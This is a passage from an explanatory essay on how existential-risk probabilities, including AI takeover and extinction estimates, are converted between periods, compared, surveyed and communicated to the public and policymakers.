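| Tournament experts | 94% | 0.062 | 78 | 0.079% | 7.6% |
| Summit survey | 75% | 0.288 | 74 | 0.39% | 32% |

Bostrom's figure of 25% can't be converted to an annual rate because he gave no end date. The rate would be 0.29% a year if the figure covers the next hundred years, but about 0.029% if it covers the next thousand.

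Shlegeris gave both dates for his estimate of 35% in ten years, but converting it to a per-century probability would still be a mistake. The conversion gives 99% in a hundred years by assuming a constant rate, whereas an AI takeover is mostly a step risk. A world that had got through the arrival of very capable AI would probably not face the same danger again every decade.

The summit survey has a milder version of the same problem. Half the respondents gave artificial general intelligence at least an even chance of arriving by 2033, so they may expect most of the danger well before 2100. In that case, their implied risk over a hundred years would be only slightly above 25%, and the 32% in the table would be too high.

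Aird's database also includes figures that aren't probabilities of catastrophe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. That could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half.

### How much disagreement is left

The table has eight estimates of extinction risk, if Simpson's figure is counted as one. The published figures range from 0.2% to 30%, a factor of 150. Converted to risks over a hundred years, they range from 1.2% to about 30%, a factor of 24.

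Most of the reduction in the range comes from converting the two annual rates, from Wells and Simpson. As published, they are the lowest of the eight estimates, but compounded over a century they are among the highest. Without them, the range narrows only from a factor of 30 to a factor of 17. Conversion also reverses the order of Leslie and the Oxford conference. Leslie's minimum of 30% is higher than the conference's median of 19%, but when both are converted to a century, his minimum is about a third of the conference's median.

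Converting estimates to the same period sometimes increases the disagreement between them. Beard and colleagues illustrate the range of results from the Doomsday Argument with Gott's chance of under 2.5% that humanity fails to last another 5,100 years and Simpson's 20% chance that it fails to last another century. These percentages differ by a factor of eight, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than 200 when both cover the same hundred years.

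Differences in the event being estimated can matter more than differences in the period. The summit survey's 25% and the superforecasters' 1% have nearly the same end date, so converting them to a common period barely narrows the gap. But the survey's figure also covers futures in which people survive but lose control. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who commented on the survey, puts the chance of literal extinction at around 25% if AI takes over. Applying that to the whole 25% gives a 6% risk of extinction, the same as the tournament experts' median and six times the superforecasters'. This adjustment is rough, since Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover and the other respondents may disagree with him.

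The people giving the estimates also differ. The survey's organizers acknowledge that someone who thinks the risk is tiny is unlikely to attend a summit about it. One commenter added that the organizers drew heavily on a single circle within AI safety. Even so, the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Some estimates differ greatly even when they cover the same period. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over a hundred years at 1 in 30. James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, puts the chance of extinction from them over the same period at 1 in 500,000, according to Aird's database. Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, but that can't plausibly explain a factor of 17,000.

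Estimates from different years may also differ because the risk itself has changed or because what people know about it has changed. Ord made this distinction in his 2024 talk. He thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen for both reasons. Countries were on course to emit less than the worst scenarios assumed, and scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen since he wrote his book.

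#### The danger of averaging them

A copy of Aird's database converts eight of the estimates and averages them, giving a mean of 18.2% per century and a median of 17.6%. The arithmetic is right, but the average combines estimates of different events, namely extinction, existential catastrophe and the end of present civilization. Rees's figure, which is for a civilizational setback that people might survive, accounts for more than a third of the total. Without it, the mean is 13.5%.

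Averaging also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Aird warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people who made them had seen one another's figures. The estimates could therefore agree closely and still all be wrong.

### Five common mistakes

An estimate of existential risk by 2100 can be misread as an estimate for every century. In his paper on the time of perils, Thorstad defined existential risk pessimism as the view that risk *per century* is very high, and cited Ord and the Oxford conference as examples, though both gave a figure for only one period. When a commenter pointed this out, Thorstad agreed that his wording was misleading. He had defined the view as a claim about this century in an earlier draft, but then had to keep repeating that he was also assuming constant risk.

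Ord gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential, so he clearly doesn't believe that every century carries a 1 in 6 risk. If humanity has a 5/6 chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, its chance of avoiding one in all later centuries must be at least 60%. A constant risk of 1 in 6 per century would bring that chance below 60% in less than three centuries.

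At least one later comparison of surveys read existential catastrophe as extinction and reported the summit's 25% as a probability of human extinction. One respondent had put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Others disagreed about what disempowerment includes. One would not count a future without today's kind of humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

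The same mistake can create a false trend. The Oxford conference's median for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 was 5%. In a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, the median was 30% for a future drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes in a footnote that the conference asked only about extinction by 2100. The two medians therefore do not show that experts had become six times as worried.

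An estimate of "global catastrophic risk" may or may not refer to extinction. Simpson's abstract gives "a global catastrophic risk of 0.2% per year". Beard and colleagues list this as a chance that humanity won't survive, while Aird notes that the wording suggests something less than extinction. Beard and colleagues are probably right about the event, because Simpson's calculation concerns how many people will ever be born, and a disaster that killed a quarter of humanity wouldn't end births. Their figure of 20% for the century looks like 0.2% multiplied by 100, whereas compounding gives 18%. A reader who sees only the phrase "global catastrophic risk" could easily take either figure for the chance of a much smaller disaster.

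Comparing one group's mean with another's median can exaggerate their disagreement. In July 2019, Metaculus forecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 had a median of 1% and a mean of 8%. That mean is eight times the tournament superforecasters' median of 1%, although the two groups' medians match. The summit survey's mean was 34%, nine percentage points above its median, because nine of the 59 respondents answered 70% or more.

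A "p(doom)" with no deadline can't be converted to an annual rate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. That is 1.6% a year if she meant within ten years, but 0.16% if she meant within a hundred. Without deadlines, it is also impossible to tell whether someone has changed their mind. Aird's database lists Shlegeris at 50% in 2020 for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, with no deadline. His 35% in 2026 is for a takeover within ten years, so he might now be more or less worried than he was.

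### The car-crash comparison of 2016

In *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (*The Atlantic*, April 2016), Robinson Meyer wrote that the average American was more than five times likelier to die in a human-extinction event than in a car crash. He took the comparison from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues published by the Global Challenges Foundation.

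The extinction rate behind it was the 0.1% a year that Stern had used as an allowance in a discount rate. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman traces how this allowance became a forecast. The report's main text stated that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. A full-page quotation then added the comparison with car crashes, beginning "If this estimate is correct". Meyer's article presented a 9.5% chance of extinction within a hundred years as the Foundation's own estimate.

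After a critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern had only made an assumption, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues published a correction, linked to the criticism and asked *The Atlantic* to change its article. The magazine did so, but its correction note gave the assumed chance as 0.01 a year, which is ten times too high.

Other outlets added their own mistakes. Geier (2016), in the *Fortune* article *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die*, converted a 1 in 120 lifetime chance of dying in a crash to 1.2%; the correct figure is 0.83%. He also described the 9.5% figure for a century as "annualized". Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, reported that the researchers had to add context to their statistic, but still repeated the 9.5%.

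The comparison was right about car crashes. Meyer gave the annual risk of dying in one as 1 in 9,395, which is about 1 in 120 over a lifetime of 78 years. The compounding was also right, since 0.1% a year is 9.5% over a century. The error was in the 0.1% annual extinction rate, which nobody had estimated.

The phrase "average American" was a smaller problem. Dividing 0.1% by 1 in 9,395 gives a ratio of about nine, not five. The wording in the report was "a typical person", and "more than five times" would fit the world as a whole, where road crashes killed about 1.25 million people a year and the ratio was nearly six.

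Extinction could still be a likelier cause of death for an American than a car crash. This is true if the extinction risk is above 0.0106% a year, or about 1.1% a century. The tournament superforecasters' median implies an average of 0.013% a year, and the experts' median implies 0.079%, more than seven times the crash risk. These averages are a poor guide to older people's risk, because the superforecasters expected most of the risk from AI to come late in the century. But nearly every estimate in the table implies a rate above the threshold, so anyone who finds the comparison absurd should reject those estimates too.

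Cotton-Barratt and colleagues were writing mainly about events that kill more than a tenth of humanity, including extinction. Such events would add to a typical person's risk of dying in proportion to the share of people they kill. A 1% annual chance of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would add 0.1 percentage points to that person's annual risk.

### Ten methods and their ratings

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI.

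They rated ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. The last column here matches the methods to estimates discussed above.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low | Wells, Simpson |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low | Asteroids, volcanoes |
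| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Nuclear war |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium | None |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High | Climate, pandemics |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low | Bostrom, Rees |
| Simple surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Oxford conference, summit survey |
| Weighted surveys | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low | None |
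| Structured discussion among experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium | 2022 tournament |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Metaculus |

A fault tree works backwards from a disaster through the combinations of failures that could cause it. A Bayesian network does something similar but can also represent failures that make one another more likely. Both require a good understanding of the system, so they still depend on judgement when the disaster has never happened.

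Calculations based on data can also differ widely. Beard and colleagues describe two papers that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research. The two estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude because the researchers used different inputs.

The ratings are informal, but they help explain the comparison table. The table's high figures for extinction come from a simple survey and two versions of the Doomsday Argument, all rated weak for uncertainty. Better methods still haven't produced agreement. Beard and colleagues wanted more structured discussion among experts, and noted in 2020 that no superforecasters had tried to predict human extinction. The 2022 tournament included both structured discussion and superforecasters, but its medians still differed, at 1% and 6%.

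Seth Baum replied in the same journal, *Futures*, in 2020. He found that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results. He also argued that decisions only sometimes require a probability of existential catastrophe, and that analysts should start from the decisions people face. For example, a government choosing between two ways to prevent the same kind of laboratory accident may only need to know which is more cost-effective.

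Beard and colleagues argue that people need numbers to set priorities and to weigh one risk against another, as when a technology that protects against one danger creates a different one. That is true of some decisions, but Baum's second point limits the argument, because an estimate that takes more resources to produce is worth having only if it could change what someone does.

### Whether governments should use such figures

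In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that forecasting existential risk can be a reasonable academic activity. But they object to governments restricting people's freedom based on a number that nobody can justify to those the restrictions would harm, such as companies that would lose access to open AI models.

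An estimate of the probability of extinction from AI could be based on past cases, theory or personal judgement. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there is no comparable set of cases for extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate how often large asteroids strike by combining physics with the record of smaller impacts, but nobody has a similar theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgements, which vary widely. In one forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

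Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from a forecaster's record whether she exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an answer below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

This is a strong argument against relying on the difference between 1% and 0.01%, but it is weaker for larger estimates. A modest number of ordinary questions would be enough to reveal that someone regularly said 25% when the true chance was 1%. The remaining doubt is whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to extinction.

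Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates may be too high, partly because people who believe AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and partly because a high p(doom) can signal commitment within AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of specific AI milestones, which can be checked against events. That is an advantage, but the tournament's forecasters were badly wrong about some of those milestones, generally because they expected AI to improve too slowly.

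titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, reaches a similar conclusion about existential risk in general. One example uses records of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next fifty years. But the data cover only about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times lower. If so much data can't settle the question for terrorism, it is hard to see how less data could settle it for AI.

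The usual defence of rough numbers, which titotal also describes, is that people have to make decisions anyway. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania still knows that it is between ten and a trillion, and a guess uses that knowledge. The reply is that a guess about the probability of extinction can be wrong by far more, because that probability, unlike a population, has hardly any natural limits.

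A government that rejects the numbers still has to decide what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If the probabilities are too unreliable to justify restrictions, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would make things worse, and a policy should be tested against the possibility that the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has the burden of proof, which is a principle about how governments should treat their citizens and can't be confirmed or refuted by risk estimates.

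How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Suppose a cheap programme to detect new pathogens is worthwhile if the total risk of extinction is above 0.1% a century. All eight extinction estimates in the table are at least ten times higher, so a government could rely on an estimate that was almost ten times too high and still be right to fund the programme. Now suppose a costly ban on some technology is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%. Five of the eight estimates are below 10% and three are above it, so whether the ban seems justified depends on which estimate the government chooses. Even the case for the detection programme isn't certain, because all eight estimates could be too high for the same reasons.

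## Asking for and reporting a figure

Estimates of extinction risk also depend on how the question is asked. In one survey of the public, a different version of the question lowered the typical answer from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million.

### Percentages, odds and examples

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates about the same risks. They answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fall between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%).

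The researchers then surveyed people from the same sample again, this time first showing them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked for the number X that would make extinction by 2100 a "1-in-X" chance. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the medians when people answered in percentages.

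The new version changed both the format and the examples, so either could explain the drop. The format could matter because people mostly meet percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where values between 5% and 95% are normal, and odds in lotteries. "1 in 10 million" is also easier to write than "0.00001%". The examples could matter because of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards numbers a person has just seen. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, and has just read a list that includes 1 in 10 million, may choose a number near the bottom of the list.

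A follow-up gives some evidence of anchoring. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes repeating the exercise without the lowest examples. Several people then chose the lowest remaining number. Karger says they might be badly calibrated, or might just mean that the risk is very low. He doesn't say how many people did this, so the follow-up doesn't show that anchoring explains the whole drop.

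A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results suggested a way to test whether the examples or the odds format lowered the answers. One group would see the rare examples, with lightning given as 0.0003%, and answer in percentages. Another would see only common events, such as a die landing on five, and answer in odds. The examples would be responsible if only the first group's answers fell, and the format would be responsible if only the second group's did.

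Neither of the public's medians is believable as a considered estimate. The lower of the two fossil estimates for mammals, 1 extinction per 2.5 million years for each species, implies about a 1 in 32,000 chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100. A total risk of 1 in 15 million would make humanity nearly 500 times safer than that, even with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens included. The 5% can't have been based on much thought or evidence either if a list of examples and a new format could reduce it so far. The public's agreement with the experts is therefore very weak evidence that the experts are right.

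Examples can also make a guess more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual chance is around 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger says nobody yet knows whether examples help on average.

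Whether the format affects experts matters more. In September 2024, Karger said the institute hadn't tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement, expected a weaker effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but a much weaker effect would still be large. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' median of 3% by a factor of only 100, it would be 0.03%, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' 0.38%.

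The tournament's participants had anchors of their own. Their briefing on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%.

One of the Forecasting Research Institute's research aims is to find better ways of asking about low probabilities. Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that tests different formats on events whose frequencies are known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others, but no full results seem to have appeared since. Formats that improve accuracy on these events may not do so for events that have never happened.

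Until then, anyone who publishes a survey should print the exact question, the answer options and any examples next to the result. Giving half the respondents percentages and the other half odds would take almost no extra work and would show how much the result depends on the format.

### The choice of answers

A survey's answer options can limit what it finds. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2013 survey in which Randle and Eckersley asked 2,073 people in four countries about the next hundred years. They labelled their lowest option, 1 in 100, "No chance, almost no chance" and 2 in 10 "Slight possibility". Someone who ticked the lowest box might have meant 1% or one in a billion.

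Greenberg offered respondents eighteen options in 2017, six of them below 1%. Across several surveys, the median answer he got for extinction within fifty years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%. The two extremes came from samples of more than 200 people who were asked the same question in the same words. The means varied much less, from 11% to 18%. A likely reason the medians varied so much is that respondents were split between those who chose a tiny number and those who chose 1% or more. When the split is nearly even, a few respondents can move the median from one group's answers to the other's.

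Wide answer bands can also hide large differences between low estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk at Harvard by Soares, an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey asked for the probability of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment from AI, with no end date, assuming that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Respondents chose among seven bands, the lowest of which was "Under 5%". Most of the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts would have fallen in that band, although the two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight.

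Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Kestin and Soares compare these answers with a median of 5% from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. They acknowledge that the audience chose to attend, and that the bands and the "unimpeded" condition may have affected the answers. Because the 2023 survey lacked that condition, the comparison can't show how much of the gap is a difference of opinion about AI.

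### Asking about several periods

The 2018 survey covered 395 Americans recruited from the online work platform Mechanical Turk. Each typed a percentage for the chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, with the three questions in random order. Half the participants read "go extinct" and half read "be wiped out", but the choice of wording made no significant difference.

Averaged from 2018, the medians imply constant rates of 0.020%, 0.051% and 0.045% a year. The last two columns here give the rate for each added stretch of time, such as the years between 50 and 100:

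| Period | Median | Mean | Yearly rate from medians | Yearly rate from means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 8% | 0.020% | 0.17% |
| 100 years | 5% | 16% | 0.082% | 0.18% |
| 500 years | 20% | 29% | 0.043% | 0.042% |

The medians suggest that people expect the danger to quadruple after fifty years and then halve, but the quadrupling is probably an effect of rounding. For the 50-year question, 34% of people typed 0 and 19% typed 1, while only 5% gave anything in between. If the median had been 2.5% instead of 1%, the rate would have been nearly constant for the whole century, as it is when calculated from the means.

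The fall after the first century appears in both columns. It could mean that people expect the world to become safer, but combining different constant rates also produces a fall. People may also adjust their answers too little for a much longer period, an example of scope insensitivity.

Asking everyone about all three periods could hide this second problem, because after giving one answer, people could choose the others to be consistent with it. A commenter predicted that people who started with 50 years would give higher answers for the longer periods than people who started with 500. The data could test this, because the other answers couldn't influence each person's first one, but nobody seems to have published that analysis. If people who saw only one period typically answered 5% whatever its length, the implied yearly rate would be 0.10% from the 50-year question and 0.01% from the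 500-year one.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey that gave AI researchers different versions of a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. With no time limit, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. When the question added "within the next 100 years", the median was still 5% and the mean was only slightly lower, at 14.4%.

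This would make sense if researchers see AI mainly as a step risk that humanity will face this century. But the answers to a third version suggest that many weren't reading the question so closely. That version covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, yet its median was 10%, double the median for the broader question. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a group with such inconsistent medians might easily have overlooked a time limit.

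Longer periods can also change what a disagreement seems to be about. Karger describes a later project that brought together 22 people with opposing views of AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30% for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which also included AI halving the population and greatly reducing human wellbeing.

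If the annual risk had stayed constant, the answers for 2100 would have implied a risk over a thousand years of about 98% for the concerned group and 1.3% for the sceptics. Evidently the concerned group expected most of the danger to come early, while the sceptics expected it to come late. The wider set of outcomes explains some of the sceptics' increase, but probably not a factor of 300. Someone who had asked only about 2100 might have concluded that the sceptics thought AI was safe.

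It therefore helps to ask each person about at least two periods, show them the yearly rates their answers imply, and let them revise any answer whose rate they don't believe. A separate group should answer about only one period, as a check on whether the comparison affects people's answers.

### Showing how much people disagree

A median alone doesn't show how widely a group's estimates vary. Among the 88 superforecasters in the tournament's raw data, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the 29 AI experts gave probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty for 2100, but their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

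The gap between the groups also depends on the date. The AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, but the difference grew from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points over the same dates.

The choice between ratios and percentage points affects whether the AI experts and superforecasters seem to have persuaded each other. During the tournament, the AI experts' median for 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. Karger puts little weight on the change either way, partly because many participants dropped out.

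Confidence intervals can make these results look more certain than they are. The 95% intervals for the superforecasters' and experts' estimates of total extinction risk have upper limits only two to five times their lower limits. These intervals measure how precisely the sample estimates each group's median. Recruiting more people would narrow them even if people disagreed as much as before, and they don't reflect how unsure each forecaster was.

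Reporting the range of the middle half of answers and the number of people who answered zero gives readers more information. An exact zero could mean "impossible" or "too small to bother with", so a survey should let people write "less than 1 in a billion" instead.

Readers also need to know who was in the group, which "Experts say 6%" leaves out. According to comments on the institute's announcement, 51% of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which existential risk is a prominent cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

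### One trip or a lifetime of trips

Readers react differently to the same risk when it is given for a longer period. The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein pointed this out in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), when few American drivers wore seat belts. The chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, which is easy to ignore. Over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of dying was about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about a third. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime risk were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered one trip at a time, though favourable answers don't guarantee that people will wear them.

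Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found a similar effect with floods. People who were told the risk of flooding over a longer period, such as thirty years, perceived more danger than people who were told the risk for one year. A 1% chance each year is a 26% chance over thirty years, so both groups can see correct numbers and form different impressions.

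The right period depends on the decision. A homeowner who renews her insurance every year can use the yearly risk, but someone deciding where to build a house should look at the risk over its lifetime. A writer can make existential risk sound more alarming by quoting Ord's 1 in 6 a century, or less alarming by quoting 0.18% a year. If the danger accumulates steadily, giving both figures avoids choosing one for its effect. For a step risk, a cumulative probability for an earlier date is a more useful second figure than a yearly rate.

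### Words, numbers, scales and colours

Words are the least precise way to report a risk. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) describes an experiment with the official vocabulary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "unlikely" as 0–33% and "exceptionally unlikely" as 0–1%. Ord's total of 1 in 6 and the superforecasters' 1% would both be "unlikely". Ord's estimates for nuclear war and asteroids would both be "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is a thousand times the second. People also differ widely in the numbers they attach to such phrases.

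Numerical probabilities can also confuse people. In *General Performance on a Numeracy Scale among Highly Educated Samples* (Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer, 2001), only about a fifth of participants could convert a 1 in 1,000 chance into 0.1%.

The table shows two of Ord's estimates for the century in several formats, and gives a mistake that readers could easily make with each format. The colours in the last row are other researchers' ratings.

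| Format | AI | Asteroids and comets | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 10% | 0.0001% | Miscounting the zeros |
| 1 in N | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million | Taking a larger N for a larger risk |
| Fixed denominator | 100,000 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | Noticing the count and ignoring the million |
| Logarithm | −1 | −6 | Treating each step as the same amount of risk |
| IPCC phrase | Unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely | Substituting one's own meaning |
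| Colour | Red | Green | Reading the colour as probability alone |

For a single risk, "1 in 10 (10%)" is probably the safest choice, because readers can check each format against the other. In a list, using the same denominator for every risk makes their order obvious. A chart that includes both asteroid and AI risk needs a logarithmic scale, because anything below 0.1% would be invisible on a linear one. But on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1 to 3 in a million looks as big as a rise from 10% to 30%, and a forecast of zero can't be plotted.

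Since 1999, astronomers have used the Torino scale to rate possible asteroid impacts in the next hundred years. Each possible impact gets a whole number from 0 to 10, based on its probability and energy, and a colour from white to red. In February 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 was at level 3, in the yellow band, when NASA put its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%. About a week later it was back at 0, because new observations had almost ruled out an impact. The public can use the level to judge how much attention an object deserves, but not to work out the probability of an impact.

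Specialists use the Palermo scale, which allows for the waiting time:

PS = log₁₀(P / (f × T))

P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it, and f is the yearly frequency of impacts at least as energetic. The standard formula for f is 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the energy in megatons of TNT. Suppose an object has a 1% chance of a 10-megaton impact ten years from now. Impacts at least that large happen about 0.0048 times a year, or 0.048 times in ten years. The 1% is about a fifth of that, so the score is about −0.7. A score of 0 would mean that this object is as likely to hit as all other objects of at least that energy combined over the same ten years.

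The method requires a known background frequency, which advanced AI and engineered pathogens don't have. One could instead compare total extinction risk with the natural rate. The superforecasters' 1% by 2100 works out to an average annual risk about 110 times the tightest upper bound on the natural rate, which gives a score of about 2. That score would be a minimum, because the natural rate may be below the bound, provided the bound holds for modern humans.

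Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, proposed a version of the Torino scale for such risks. It assigns each risk one of six colours based on its probability over the next century, where an estimate exists, and the user can adjust the colour for severity and other factors. They rated AI red; full-scale nuclear war and synthetic biology orange; natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming yellow; and asteroids green.

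The scale always covers a century, so readers don't have to convert between periods, and using a colour avoids false precision. But because of the adjustments, two orange hazards may have quite different probabilities. The colour also depends on whose estimate is used, so someone who used the superforecasters' numbers instead of Ord's might well choose a different colour for AI. The scale may work for a poster or a briefing, as long as the probability, its period and its author appear beside the colour.

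### A complete sentence

Everything that a stated probability has to specify fits in one sentence, if a long one, along with some idea of how wrong the number might be. For Ord's estimate, it could read:

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a chance of about 1 in 6 (17%) that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential between 2020 and 2120. The estimate covers all natural and human-made causes and allows for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent such an outcome. He thought his estimates for individual hazards could easily be three times too high or too low.
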